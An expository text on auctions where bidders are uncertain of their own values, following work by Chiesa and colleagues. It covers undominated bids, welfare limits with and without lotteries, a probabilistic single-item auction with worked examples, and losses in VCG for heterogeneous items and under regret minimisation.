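In *Knightian Robustness of Single-Parameter Domains*, Chiesa and colleagues extend the result to settings in which each bidder values every outcome in a publicly known set equally and all other outcomes at zero, so one number describes her valuation. Their examples include deciding whether to provide a public good and buying a route through a network from the owners of its links.

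Some mechanisms make truthful reporting weakly dominant for bidders who know their values. In any such mechanism, if a bidder knows only a set of candidate values, every undominated report lies between the lowest and highest candidates.

To see why, hold the other reports fixed and let *f*(*z*) be a bidder's probability of getting an outcome she wants when she reports *z*. In a truthful mechanism, *f* never falls as *z* rises, and her expected price for reporting *v* is *v* × *f*(*v*) minus the area under *f* from 0 to *v*. Let *L* be her lowest candidate and let *v* be some lower report. If her true value is θ, replacing *v* with *L* raises her expected utility by

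(*f*(*L*) − *f*(*v*))(θ − *L*) + ∫ (*f*(*z*) − *f*(*v*)) d*z*,

where the integral runs from *v* to *L*. Neither part can be negative, because θ is at least *L* and *f* never falls. In a second-price auction with *L* = 4, *v* = 2 and a highest rival bid of 3, the first part is θ − 4 and the second is 1. They add up to θ − 3, her gain from winning at a price of 3.

This shows that *L* is never worse than *v*. *L* must also be better in some case, which is why the theorem requires truthful reporting to be weakly dominant. If two different candidate values always gave her the same utility from *L* as from *v*, the two reports would have the same winning probability and expected price against all rival reports. A bidder who knew her value was *v* could then report *L* without losing any utility, so truthful reporting would not be weakly dominant. A fixed posted price fails the requirement because,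 at a price of 75 for example, a bidder who values the item at 80 does equally well by reporting 90.

With whole-number bids, Chiesa and colleagues use a related condition, distinguishable monotonicity, in *Knightian Auctions*. They define *f* for all bids, including those between whole numbers, and state the condition for *d* = 1 or *d* = 2. A rule for choosing the winner is *d*-distinguishably monotonic if *f* never falls and, for any whole-number bids *v* and *v′* with *v′* at least *v* + *d*, some combination of rival bids makes

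∫ (*f*(*z*) − *f*(*v*)) d*z* > 0,

where the integral runs from *v* to *v′*. In other words, raising her bid from *v* to *v′* must make a difference against some rival bids. With the payments described above, their lemma limits the undominated bids as follows:

- If *d* = 1, they all lie between the lowest and highest candidates.
- If *d* = 2, they all lie between one below the lowest candidate and one above the highest.

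The second-price auction meets the condition for *d* = 1 if the seller breaks ties at random. Against a rival bid of 4, a bid of 4 wins half the time and any higher bid always wins, so the integral from 4 to 5 is positive. With a fixed rule for ties, the auction meets the condition only for *d* = 2. If Ann wins all ties and the highest rival bid is 5, her chance of winning jumps only at 5, so the integral from 4 to 5 is zero. The integral is also zero for every other rival bid, which is why she could bid 4 in the rounding example.

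The lemma does not rule out dominated bids within these limits. A welfare guarantee can cover every bid in the range, so it doesn't need them all to be undominated.

Chiesa and colleagues state welfare guarantees for VCG in single-parameter settings, with δ as a sum of money. They add a guarantee for single-minded bidders, whose bundles the seller does not know in advance. The last column gives a tighter limit on the loss, found by comparing the chosen allocation with the best one. A bidder who gets what she wants in both allocations contributes the same true value to each, so only bidders who get it in exactly one can add to the loss, by at most δ each.

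| Setting | Largest shortfall, according to Chiesa and colleagues | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public good, *n* people | 2*n*δ | *n*δ |
| Route through a network with *m* links | 2*m*δ | *m*δ |
| Single-minded bidders, *n* bidders and *m* items | 2δ × the smaller of *n* and *m* | δ × the smaller of *n* and 2*m* |

Suppose three neighbours are deciding whether to hold a street festival, and each thinks it is worth somewhere from −9 to 1 to her. If all three report 1, the festival goes ahead. If their true values are all −9, welfare is −27, whereas cancelling would have given zero. The loss of 27 is close to the limit of *n*δ = 30.

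The theorem about undominated reports does not require a mechanism to find the best allocation. Take the greedy auction of Lehmann and colleagues, and suppose the seller already knows which bundle each bidder wants. Bidders who face competition for their bundles keep their bids within their candidate ranges, and the others win in any case. The greedy auction achieves at least 1/√*m* of the maximum reported welfare, so with fractional inaccuracy it guarantees

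((1 − δ)/(1 + δ))² / √*m*

of the maximum true welfare. For nine items and δ = 0.1, this is 22 per cent, compared with 33 per cent when bidders know their values exactly.

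## Designing an auction with a lottery, and the limit on every mechanism

The second-price auction uses no lottery and needs no information about δ, yet it guarantees ((1 − δ)/(1 + δ))² of the maximum social welfare. In *Knightian Auctions*, Chiesa and colleagues prove that even a designer who knows δ cannot improve on this guarantee without a lottery, whatever the designer asks of the bidders. A lottery makes a better guarantee possible, and the gain is large when there are few bidders.

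### Comparing arbitrary mechanisms

The revelation principle does not cover bidders who merely avoid dominated strategies, so a limit on all mechanisms must hold for any strategies a designer might offer, such as numbers, sets of numbers or codewords.

These strategies need not resemble the bidder's values. Suppose that, under the rules of a second-price auction, the seller swaps the bids 10 and 900 before comparing them. A bidder who knows the item is worth 10 to her should then bid 900. It is unclear whether two overlapping candidate sets always have an undominated strategy in common. Chiesa and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result, which they call the undominated intersection lemma.

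Suppose every bidder has finitely many strategies, and let *K* and *L* be two candidate sets that a bidder could have, with at least two values in common. Then for any ε > 0, there is a lottery over her strategies that are undominated for *K* and another over those undominated for *L* such that, whatever her opponents do, her chances of winning under the two lotteries differ by less than ε.

Suppose both sets contain 99 and 100. The proof goes back and forth between them:

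1. If some strategy is undominated for both sets, it can serve as both lotteries. Suppose from now on that there is no such strategy.
2. Take a strategy that is undominated for *K*. It is dominated for *L*, so some lottery over strategies undominated for *L* dominates it. Since 99 and 100 are in *L*, this lottery gives the bidder at least as much utility at both values, whatever her opponents do.
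3. Every strategy in that lottery is dominated for *K*. Replace each one with a lottery over strategies undominated for *K* that dominates it. The bidder's utility at 99 and 100 again stays the same or rises.
4. Repeat these replacements without end. For any given strategies of her opponents, her utility at 99 never falls along the chain, and neither does her utility at 100.
5. Prices are never negative, so her utility cannot exceed her value for the item. The increases must therefore shrink towards zero. Because her opponents have finitely many strategies, there is a point in the chain after which all the increases are tiny, whatever they do.
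6. Take two neighbouring lotteries beyond that point. Each gives a payoff that is a straight line in the bidder's value, with her chance of winning as its slope. The two lines almost meet at 99 and at 100, so they have almost the same slope.

In step 6, if the lines are within *e* of each other at two values *d* apart, their slopes differ by less than 2*e*/*d*. Zhu proves that the expected prices are almost equal too.

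The proof also relies on every bidder having an undominated strategy, and this is the second place it uses finiteness. Suppose all of a bidder's strategies were dominated. Some lottery dominates the first strategy, and it still does if we remove the first strategy from it and rescale the remaining probabilities. In the lottery that dominates the second strategy, we can then replace the first strategy with this rescaled lottery, and remove the second strategy in the same way. If we continue down the list, the last strategy would have to dominate itself, which is impossible.

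Unlike the result for dominant strategies, the lemma does not extend along a chain of overlapping sets. It matches one lottery for *K* with one for *L*, but it may match a different lottery for *L* with one for the next set. A mechanism can therefore treat distant sets differently, so the resulting limit is much higher than 1/*n*.

### The ceilings for one item

Suppose δ = 0.1 and values are whole numbers up to 121. Each of *n* bidders, with *n* at least 2, could have either of these candidate sets:

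- a low set, from 82 to 100
- a high set, from 99 to 121

The sets share 99 and 100, so the lemma applies. For each bidder, we take a lottery for the low set and one for the high set that give her almost the same chance of winning.

1. Let every bidder have the low set and play the corresponding lottery. At least one of them, say Ann, wins with probability at most 1/*n*.
2. Give Ann the high set and let her play the lottery for that set. Her chance of winning is still at most 1/*n*, plus a tiny amount.
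3. Her chance is an average over the strategies that the bidders' lotteries might select. For at least one combination of those strategies, it is therefore no higher than this average. All of the strategies are undominated, so a welfare guarantee has to cover this combination.
4. Let Ann's true value be 121 and everyone else's 82.

If the mechanism uses no lottery of its own, Ann's chance of winning is either 0 or 1 once the bidders have chosen their strategies. By step 3 it is below 1, so she loses, and welfare is at most 82 out of 121, or 68 per cent.

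If the mechanism can use a lottery, Ann may still win with probability about 1/*n*. With two bidders, expected welfare is then at most about (121 + 82)/2 = 101.5, or 84 per cent of the maximum.

To see the general formula, write *r* for (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), the ratio between the lowest and highest values in the widest possible set. If we ignore rounding, the low set runs from *ra* to *a* and the high set from *a* to *a*/*r*, for some amount *a*. The adversary picks *ra* for the others and *a*/*r* for Ann, so each of the others values the item at *r*² times as much as she does. Allowing for rounding, Chiesa and colleagues obtain two ceilings, which hold when *B* is at least 5/δ:

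| Mechanism | Highest possible welfare guarantee |
|---|---|
| Without a lottery | *r*² + 4/*B* |
| With a lottery | 1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*² + 4/*B* |

They write the main part of the second ceiling as

((1 − δ)² + 4δ/*n*) / (1 + δ)².

The two expressions are equal. Rearranging the one in the table gives *r*² + (1 − *r*²)/*n*, and

1 − *r*² = ((1 + δ)² − (1 − δ)²)/(1 + δ)² = 4δ/(1 + δ)².

The rounding term comes from requiring the sets to share two whole numbers instead of a single point. *A Social-Welfare Optimal Probabilistic Mechanism for Knightian Single-Good Auctions* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2012) reduces this term to 3/*B*.

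The first ceiling equals the second-price auction's guarantee, apart from rounding, so knowing δ barely helps a designer who will not use a lottery. A lottery can improve on the second-price auction only when bidders are unsure of their values, since *r* is 1 when they know them exactly.

The argument needs only two possible sets for each bidder, whereas the limit for dominant strategies needs a chain of sets from low values to high ones. But it relies on a stronger assumption about behaviour, because Ann has to act much like someone whose set is lower. In a second-price auction, she would have to bid near the bottom of her range while a rival bids near the top of his. A designer who can predict bids more precisely can exceed the ceiling. With maxmin bidders, for example, the second-price auction guarantees *r* instead of *r*².

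### The limit for several identical units

For *m* units, with δ as a sum of money, the Vickrey mechanism's welfare can fall short of the maximum by up to 2*m*δ. One might hope to halve this loss by encouraging bidders to report the midpoint of their range for each unit. In the 2015 paper, Chiesa and colleagues show that with many bidders no finite mechanism can secure such an improvement. They prove that every finite mechanism, with or without lotteries, has a case in which the shortfall is at least

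2*m*δ(1 − 1/*n*) − ε,

where ε can be as small as one likes, provided that suitable candidate sets are possible.

They give suitable sets for three units and δ = 10. A bidder values every unit at somewhere from 88 to 98, or every unit at somewhere from 80 to 90. The two sets share these valuations, among others:

(88, 88, 88), (90, 88, 88), (90, 90, 88), (90, 90, 90).

Each differs from the next in the value of just one unit. Comparing payoffs at the first two therefore isolates the chance of winning at least one unit, comparing the second and third isolates the chance of winning at least two, and so on. The back-and-forth argument then shows that two undominated lotteries, one for each set, give almost the same chance of winning each number of units.

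Now take four bidders. If all of them have the low set and play the matching lotteries, at least one expects no more than 3/4 of a unit. Give her the high set, with a true value of 98 for each unit, and let the others value each unit at 80. Expected welfare is at most about

98 × 3/4 + 80 × 9/4 = 253.50,

while giving her all three units would achieve 294. The shortfall is 40.50. It approaches 45, the value of the formula without ε, as the overlap between the sets narrows.

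Without a lottery, the bidder wins a whole number of units once everyone has chosen a strategy. If her average is 3/4, she must win none in some case, and the shortfall there is 54. This shortfall approaches 60 as the overlap narrows. The same reasoning applies whenever there are more bidders than units. In those auctions, no finite mechanism without a lottery can have a noticeably smaller worst-case loss than the Vickrey mechanism.

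With lotteries, the limit leaves more room to improve on the Vickrey mechanism when there are few bidders. For two bidders, the limit is only half the Vickrey mechanism's largest loss. The gap closes as the number of bidders grows, so Chiesa and colleagues call the Vickrey mechanism asymptotically optimal.

The restriction to finite mechanisms excludes little of practical interest. For example, the Vickrey mechanism becomes finite if bids must be whole numbers of cents up to some very large limit. Chiesa and colleagues say the theorem also covers infinite mechanisms whose outcomes vary smoothly enough with the bidders' strategies.

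### Choosing the winning probabilities

For a single item, Chiesa and colleagues construct an auction with a lottery that guarantees as much welfare as any mechanism can. Each bidder reports one number, and a higher bid gives her a better chance of winning. Bidding outside her candidate range is a dominated strategy, as it is in the second-price auction with random tie-breaking.

A bid of *v* could therefore come from a bidder whose true value is anywhere from *rv* to *v*/*r*. To reach the ceiling, the auction has to do well even if one bidder's true value is as high as her bid allows and everyone else's is as low as theirs allow. Let *f*ᵢ be bidder *i*'s chance of winning and *vᵢ* her bid, and define

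*D* = ((1 + δ)/(1 − δ))² − 1.

After some algebra, the requirement becomes

Σ *f*ⱼ*v*ⱼ + *Df*ᵢ*v*ᵢ ≥ *v*ᵢ(*n* + *D*)/*n* for every bidder *i*,

where the sum runs over all bidders, including *i*. The first term is the expected value of the winning bid. The second gives extra weight to bidder *i*'s own chance of winning, because she may have understated her value while the others overstated theirs.

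A natural first attempt is to make both sides equal for every bidder. Solving the equations gives

*f*ᵢ = (*v*ᵢ(*n* + *D*) − Σ *v*ⱼ) / (*nDv*ᵢ).

But this probability can be negative. For δ = 0.1 and bids of 100 and 60, the lower bidder's would be −0.175. Chiesa and colleagues therefore exclude bidders whose bids are too low and recalculate the probabilities for the rest.

The auction has four steps:

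1. Find the bid threshold *T*. If the *k* highest bids are the ones above the threshold, then *T* is their sum divided by *k* + *D*. Exactly one value of *k* is consistent with this, meaning that those *k* bids are above *T* and all the others are at or below it.
2. A bidder whose bid is at or below *T* cannot win.
3. A bidder whose bid *v* is above *T* wins with probability ((*n* + *D*)/(*nD*)) × (1 − *T*/*v*). These probabilities add up to at most 1. If they add up to less, the item may stay unsold.
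4. A winner who bid *v* pays *v* − (1/*f*(*v*)) ∫ *f*(*z*) d*z*, where the integral runs from 0 to *v* and *f*(*z*) is the chance she would have had with a bid of *z*. Everyone else pays nothing.

Chiesa and colleagues write the probability in step 3 in a longer but equivalent form. The seller can compute everything quickly because, for a fixed set of bidders above the threshold, *f*(*z*) has the form *a* + *b*/*z*, so the integral consists of at most *n* simple pieces.

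### Why the auction reaches the ceiling

Under the price rule, a bidder's chance of winning must not fall when she raises her bid. A higher bid can also raise the threshold. If every bidder raised her bid by 10 per cent, the threshold would rise by exactly 10 per cent, so if only one bidder does, it rises by at most 10 per cent. The ratio *T*/*v* therefore does not rise for her, and her chance of winning does not fall.

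When a bidder's rivals all bid the same amount as she does, bidding slightly more strictly increases her chance of winning. This satisfies the distinguishable monotonicity condition with *d* = 1, so every undominated bid lies between her lowest and highest candidate values.

It remains to check the requirement on the winning probabilities. From steps 1 and 3, the expected value of the winning bid is

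Σ *f*ⱼ*v*ⱼ = *T*(*n* + *D*)/*n*.

For a bidder above the threshold, the second term, *Df*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, equals (*v*ᵢ − *T*)(*n* + *D*)/*n*. Adding the first term gives *v*ᵢ(*n* + *D*)/*n*, as required. For a bidder at or below the threshold, the second term is zero, but the first is large enough on its own because *T* is at least *v*ᵢ.

The auction therefore guarantees 1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*² of the maximum welfare. It matches the ceiling apart from the term for rounding.

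### An example with bids of 100 and 60

The table shows what happens when two bidders bid 100 and 60:

| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| *D* | 8 | 0.494 |
| Bid threshold | 16 | 66.9 |
| Chance that the bid of 100 wins | 0.525 | 0.835 |
| Chance that the bid of 60 wins | 0.458 | 0 |
| Chance that the item stays unsold | 0.017 | 0.165 |
| Price if the bid of 100 wins | 19.3 | 58.4 |
| Price if the bid of 60 wins | 23.0 | – |

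For δ = 0.5, both bids count towards the threshold, which is 160/(2 + 8) = 16. The factor (*n* + *D*)/(*nD*) is 10/16, so the higher bidder wins with probability

10/16 × (1 − 16/100) = 0.525,

and the lower bidder with probability 10/16 × (1 − 16/60) ≈ 0.458.

To find the higher bidder's price, we vary her bid *z* and keep her rival's at 60. Her chance of winning is zero up to a bid of 6.67 and then 9/16 − 3.75/*z*. The area under this curve up to her actual bid of 100 is about 42.3. Dividing by 0.525, her chance of winning at that bid, gives 80.7, so she pays 100 − 80.7 = 19.3 if she wins. The lower bidder would pay more, about 23.0, because her rival's bid is higher.

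For δ = 0.1, a threshold based on both bids would be 160/2.494 = 64.2. The bid of 60 is below this, so only the bid of 100 counts, and the threshold becomes 100/1.494 = 66.9. The higher bidder wins with probability 0.835 and pays about 58.4, slightly less than in a second-price auction.

The nearly even odds for δ = 0.5 protect against two opposite mistakes. Suppose the higher bidder is an optimist whose candidate set runs from 33.3 to 100, and the lower bidder is a pessimist whose set runs from 60 to 180. If their true values are 33.3 and 180, expected welfare is

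0.525 × 33.3 + 0.458 × 180 ≈ 100,

or 55.6 per cent of the maximum. A second-price auction would give the item to the optimist and achieve only 18.5 per cent.

Suppose instead that the higher bidder is the pessimist, with a true value of 300, and the lower bidder is an optimist with a true value of 20. Expected welfare is about 166.7 out of 300, again 55.6 per cent. Shifting the odds towards either bidder would make one of these cases better and the other worse.

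### How much the lottery improves the guarantee

The table compares the auction with the two simpler ones. The figures ignore rounding.

| δ | Bidders | Random assignment | Second-price auction | Auction with a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.669 | 0.835 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
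| 0.5 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.111 | 0.12 |

For δ = 0.5, the new auction guarantees five times as much welfare as the second-price auction when there are two bidders, and three times as much when there are four. Chiesa and colleagues cite these ratios as evidence of its practical value. However, much of the advantage with two bidders comes from the second-price auction's low guarantee. Assigning the item at random already guarantees 0.5 of the maximum welfare, and the new auction adds less than 0.06.

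It improves most on the better of the two simple auctions when neither is clearly superior. With two bidders and δ = 0.25, it guarantees 0.68, compared with 0.5 for random assignment and 0.36 for the second-price auction. With many bidders, its advantage over the second-price auction, (1 − *r*²)/*n*, almost disappears.

A seller can get part of this gain with a simpler procedure that chooses between the two simple auctions at random. With two bidders and δ = 0.25, for example, the seller could assign the item at random with probability 0.78 and otherwise run a second-price auction. Bidders still have no reason to bid outside their candidate ranges, because their bids matter only in the second-price auction.

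If the second-price auction would pick the right winner, expected welfare is at least 0.22 + 0.78/2 = 0.61 of the maximum. If it would pick the wrong one, that bidder's value is still at least 0.36 of the maximum, so expected welfare is at least

0.22 × 0.36 + 0.78 × (1 + 0.36)/2 ≈ 0.61.

This procedure therefore guarantees about 0.61, which is closer to 0.68 than to 0.5.

### What the designer needs to know

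The winning probabilities in the new auction depend on δ. Chiesa and colleagues remark that similar results hold if the designer knows only an upper bound close to the true δ. With a loose upper bound, the auction still has a valid guarantee, but it can be lower than that of a second-price auction. For example, if the designer assumes δ = 0.5 when the true value is 0.1, the new auction guarantees only 0.556 with two bidders, while a second-price auction guarantees 0.669.

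Underestimating δ is more dangerous than overestimating it. In the earlier example, the optimist bids 100 for an item worth 33.3 to her, and the pessimist bids 60 though the item is worth 180 to him. If the designer wrongly believes that δ is 0.1, the pessimist cannot win and the optimist wins with probability 0.835. Expected welfare is then 0.835 × 33.3 ≈ 27.8, or about 15 per cent of the maximum.

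The designer cannot easily check the estimate from the bids, because each bid is a single number that does not show how wide the bidder's candidate set is. In the solar licence example, the seller would have to judge how unsure the least certain firm is about its own research.

### When nobody gets the item

For δ = 0.1, a bid of 100 means a true value of at least 81.8, and a bid of 60 means a true value of at most 73.3. The higher bidder therefore certainly values the item more. A second-price auction would always sell it to that bidder, but under the lottery the seller keeps it with probability 0.165. With ten bidders and only one above the threshold, this probability rises to almost 0.3.

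Chiesa and colleagues note that the auction can be changed so that someone always gets the item, but they omit the proof, which is more complicated. One change that works is to give any leftover probability to the highest bidder, or split it equally among bidders tied for highest, and recalculate the prices with the formula in step 4.

If the highest bidder raises her bid, the threshold rises and her rivals' chances fall or stay at zero. She now gets the leftover probability, so her own chance cannot fall. A lower bidder who overtakes her also gains the leftover probability. Raising a bid still never lowers the chance of winning, and a bidder tied with rivals can still strictly improve her chance by bidding more than they do. Undominated bids therefore stay within the candidate ranges.

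For any given bids, the change cannot lower welfare, because an item that would have gone unsold now goes to a bidder whose value for it is at least zero. The guarantee still holds. With δ = 0.1, the bidder who bids 100 now wins for certain and pays about 61.8. With δ = 0.5, that bidder's chance of winning rises from 0.525 to 0.542, while the bidder who bids 60 still wins with probability 0.458.

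### When the lower bidder wins

Selling the item every time leaves a more basic cost, since the lottery often favours a lower bid even when that bid does reflect a lower value. Suppose δ = 0.5 and two bidders have candidate sets from 50 to 150 and from 30 to 90. Both bid their midpoints, 100 and 60, and their true values equal these bids on average. A second-price auction then achieves an average welfare of 100. The original auction with a lottery achieves

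0.525 × 100 + 0.458 × 60 = 80,

which is exactly what random assignment would achieve. The two are equal whenever all the bids are above the threshold, because the expected value of the winning bid is then the average bid. Giving the leftover probability to the highest bidder raises the figure only to about 81.7.

A seller who chooses the lottery in this case gives up almost a fifth of the average welfare to protect against a combination of optimism and pessimism. That may be worthwhile if there are only two bidders and the seller has no idea how they choose their bids. If they tend to bid near their midpoints, as most of Banerjee and Shogren's subjects did when they knew the odds, the second-price auction is better.

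## Selling different items with the VCG mechanism

Chiesa and colleagues showed that in a Vickrey auction of identical units, a bidder can safely correct her report one unit at a time. When the items differ, VCG requires her to report a value for each bundle, and each value affects several decisions. For example, her reported value for a desk and a chair together helps determine both whether she gets the chair in addition to the desk and whether she gets the desk in addition to the chair. That value can be too high for the first decision but right for the second, so she may have no safe way to correct it.

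In their 2014 paper on VCG, Chiesa and colleagues calculate how much welfare this can cost. With two bidders, *m* items and δ as the money width for each bundle, there are candidate sets and undominated reports for which social welfare falls short of the maximum by at least

(2^*m* − 3)δ.

### An example with a desk and a chair

For two items, the formula gives a shortfall of δ. Here is their construction with δ = 10:

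| | Desk | Chair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's candidate values | 95 to 105 | 95 to 105 | 95 to 105 |
| Ann's report | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Beth's candidate values | 5 to 15 | 15 to 25 | 115 to 125 |
| Beth's report | 5 | 15 | 115 |

Ann has little use for a second piece of furniture and doesn't know which piece would suit her better. Reported welfare is 120 if she gets both pieces, and 115 if Beth gets both or if they get one each, no matter who gets which. VCG therefore gives both pieces to Ann.

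The two pieces together are worth at most 105 to Ann and at least 115 to Beth, so giving both to Ann leaves welfare at least 10 below the maximum. This holds for every combination of true values, so there is a loss even without an adversary. If the two pieces together are worth 95 to Ann and 125 to Beth, the loss is 30.

Ann also loses at least 10, because she pays 115, the welfare Beth would have had without her, for furniture worth at most 105. In a second-price auction, an undominated bid can never lead to a certain loss like this.

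### Why Ann's report is undominated

Beth reports the lowest value in each of her ranges, which is one of her candidate valuations. If it is the true one, no other report can be better for her, and any different report would be strictly worse against some rival, because her reported values rise with every item added to a bundle. Therefore no other report dominates hers.

Ann's report for both pieces is 15 above her highest candidate value, but lowering it could leave her worse off. Suppose a rival wants only the desk and values it at 8. Reported welfare is 120 if Ann gets both pieces, and 110 + 8 = 118 if she gets just the chair and the rival gets the desk, so she gets both and pays 8. If the chair alone is worth 95 to her and both pieces are worth 105, her utility is 105 − 8 = 97. Had she reported 115 for both, she would have got only the chair, for free, and her utility would have been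 95.

Ann's report for the chair is also too high, but she has a reason to keep it when she faces a different rival. This rival urgently needs one piece of furniture and values the chair at 1,000, the desk at 992 and both at 1,000. Reported welfare is 1,100 if Ann gets the desk and 1,102 if she gets the chair, so she gets the chair and pays 8. If the chair is worth 105 to her and the desk 95, her utility is again 97. If she had reported 105 for the chair, she would have got the desk for free and her utility would have been 95.

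In both cases, only the difference between two of Ann's numbers matters. Her report rises by 10 from the desk to the chair and by 10 from the chair to both pieces. Each rise is reasonable, because the true difference could be as much as 10. But together they put both pieces 20 above the desk alone, and the true difference there cannot be 20.

The mistake hurts Ann if a third rival wants only the chair and values it at 15. She then gets both pieces and pays 15, although adding the chair to the desk is worth at most 10 to her. To avoid this, she would have to narrow the gap between her bids for the desk and for both pieces. That means shrinking at least one of the two steps, which would leave her worse off against one of the first two rivals.

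The general proof works in the same way. Chiesa and colleagues list the bundles so that each one comes after all the smaller bundles it contains, and Ann's report rises by δ from each bundle to the next. Now compare it with any other report that might dominate it:

1. If the other report rises by less at some step, a rival can set the price of moving up that step between the two rises. Ann's original report gets her the later bundle at less than δ extra, which is better if the true difference is δ.
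2. If the other report rises by at least δ at every step and by more at some step, it puts the full collection even further above the first bundle. A rival can then make it pay more for that difference than Ann's original report would, when the true difference is at most δ.
3. If the two reports rise equally at every step, one is higher than the other by the same amount for every bundle. A rival can then set the price of the first bundle between the two reports. Ann's original number for that bundle is in the middle of her candidate range, so it gives the better result for some true value.

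A similar argument rules out lotteries over reports.

### What happens with more items

Adding an item roughly doubles the number of steps. If Ann's candidate range is still 95 to 105 for every bundle and δ is still 10, the construction gives:

| Items | Bundles | Ann's report for all items | Beth's candidate values for all items | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 120 | 115 to 125 | at least δ = 10 |
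| 3 | 7 | 160 | 155 to 165 | at least 5δ = 50 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,320 | 10,315 to 10,325 | at least 1,021δ = 10,210 |

With ten items, VCG gives everything to Ann and achieves about 1 per cent of the maximum welfare. Giving all ten items to the winner of a coin toss would achieve about half the maximum. The same loss can occur with more than two bidders, since the additional bidders may value every bundle at zero.

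With identical units, the shortfall is at most 2*m*δ, where δ is the width for each unit. A bidder's total for ten units can then be off by 10δ, one δ per unit. Here, with different items, her value for the full collection is uncertain by only δ, but her report for it can be off by more than 1,000δ. Chiesa and colleagues found that when each bidder's valuation is a single number, undominated reports stay within the candidate range, so errors cannot build up this way.

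The loss depends on bidders being unsure of their values. Zhu proves that if bidders know their values exactly and VCG breaks ties at random, every combination of undominated reports leads to the maximum welfare. Some of these reports can be false. For example, a bidder who values one item at 6, another at 10 and the pair at 8 can report 7 for the pair without harm, because VCG would never give her both items when it could give her the second alone.

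### When the inaccuracy is a fraction of the value

Zhu's thesis also contains a version of the theorem in which each bundle's candidate values lie within a fraction δ of a midpoint. It covers any number of bidders *n* ≥ 2, any number of items *m* ≥ 2, any δ strictly between 0 and 1 and any rule for breaking ties. Values can be any non-negative amounts of money. Under these conditions, there are candidate sets, true valuations and undominated reports for which VCG achieves at most

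((1 − δ)/(1 + δ))^(2^*m* − 2)

of the maximum social welfare. Zhu calls this fraction doubly exponentially small, because the exponent itself grows exponentially with the number of items.

| Items | Limit for δ = 0.01 | Limit for δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 10 | about 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁸⁹ |

This limit, unlike the exponentially small one for dominant strategies, does not require extra items to reduce a bundle's value. In Zhu's example, adding items to a bundle never lowers its true value for either bidder.

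Simpler mechanisms can therefore have better guarantees. If adding items to a bundle never lowers its value, the seller can sell everything as one lot in a second-price auction. The winner's true value for the lot is at least ((1 − δ)/(1 + δ))² times the highest true value any bidder has for it, which is at least 1/*n* of the maximum welfare. With two bidders and δ = 0.1, this guarantees 33 per cent of the maximum welfare for any number of items, already more than VCG can guarantee for three items.

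In another of Zhu's examples, each bidder names a single bundle and a value for it, and the seller runs a second-price auction on those values. But Zhu doubts that such simplifications can guarantee a fraction that depends only on δ, and mentions an unpublished technique for ruling out such a guarantee for mechanisms that pick the best allocation from a fixed list.

### Bidders who minimise their largest regret

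In the example with ten items, Ann reports 10,320 for a collection she knows is worth at most 105 to her. Such a report seems unlikely, even though no other report dominates it. The theorem therefore mainly shows that the prediction that bidders avoid dominated strategies is too weak to support a good guarantee for VCG.

Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014), in *Knightian Robustness from Regret Minimization*, consider bidders who use a stricter test. The regret of a report is the most that a bidder could wish she had gained by reporting something else, once she knew her true valuation and her rivals' reports. In the earlier notation, the regret of *s* for a bidder with candidate set *K* is the largest value of

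max *u*(θ, *s′*, *t*) − *u*(θ, *s*, *t*)

for any θ in *K* and any rival reports *t*, where the maximum is over all her possible reports *s′*. A regret-minimising bidder picks a report for which this figure is as low as possible.

Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction has the candidate set {4, 7, 21} for her value. If she bids *b* and narrowly loses, she may have missed a gain of 21 − *b*. If she narrowly wins, she may have lost *b* − 4. Bidding 12.5, the midpoint of 4 and 21, minimizes the larger of these amounts by making both 8.5. If she made the maxmin bid of 4 and the item turned out to be worth 21, she could regret missing a gain of almost 17.

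Ann's report of 120 for the desk and chair has a regret of at least 25. A rival might offer just under 120 for both pieces, and Ann would then pay almost that much for furniture that may be worth only 95 to her.

### Why midpoints have a regret of at most δ

When there are several items, a bidder can report the midpoint of her candidate range for every bundle. Chiesa and colleagues prove that her regret from this report is at most δ. Let θ be her true valuation and hold her rivals' reports fixed.

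1. Let *T* be the bundle she would get by reporting θ, and *S* the bundle she gets by reporting midpoints. Let *W*(*T*) and *W*(*S*) be her rivals' reported welfare in each case.
2. In VCG, her utility is her true value plus her rivals' reported welfare, minus an amount she cannot affect. Her regret in this case is therefore θ(*T*) + *W*(*T*) − θ(*S*) − *W*(*S*).
3. When she reported midpoints, VCG chose the allocation with *S*. So mid(*S*) + *W*(*S*) is at least mid(*T*) + *W*(*T*), where mid is her reported midpoint.
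4. Her regret is therefore at most (θ(*T*) − mid(*T*)) + (mid(*S*) − θ(*S*)).
5. A midpoint is never more than δ/2 from the true value, so each bracket is at most δ/2 and their sum is at most δ.

This holds for any number of items, because the comparison involves only two bundles. Ann's midpoint report is 100 for every bundle, and her regret is at most 10. It can be nearly that large. If a rival wants only the desk and bids 1 for it, Ann gets the chair for free. Had she known that the chair was worth 95 to her and both pieces together 105, she would have paid 1 to get the desk as well and been 9 better off.

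### The welfare guarantee

Since midpoints have a regret of at most δ, so does every report that minimises regret. Chiesa and colleagues use this to show that VCG's social welfare falls short of the maximum by at most

2 × min(*n*, *m*) × δ

if every bidder chooses a single regret-minimising report, without randomising. They assume that VCG breaks ties in favour of smaller bundles. The proof first limits how far a bidder can understate or overstate her values.

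1. *Understating.* Take any bundle *T*, and let *b* be the most she reports for *T* or any part of it. Suppose *T* might be worth more than *b* + δ to her. A rival could value all the items at slightly more than *b* above an enormous value for the items outside *T*. She would then win nothing, though she could have bought *T* for slightly more than *b* and gained more than δ. Her regret would exceed δ, so *b* must be at least θ(*T*) − δ.
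2. *Overstating.* Suppose she wins a bundle *A* and reported *v*(*A*) for it. Because of the rule for ties, she reported less for every smaller bundle inside *A*. If *A* might be worth less than *v*(*A*) − δ to her, a rival could make her pay almost *v*(*A*) for it. She would regret not having reported less, by more than δ. So *v*(*A*) is at most θ(*A*) + δ.
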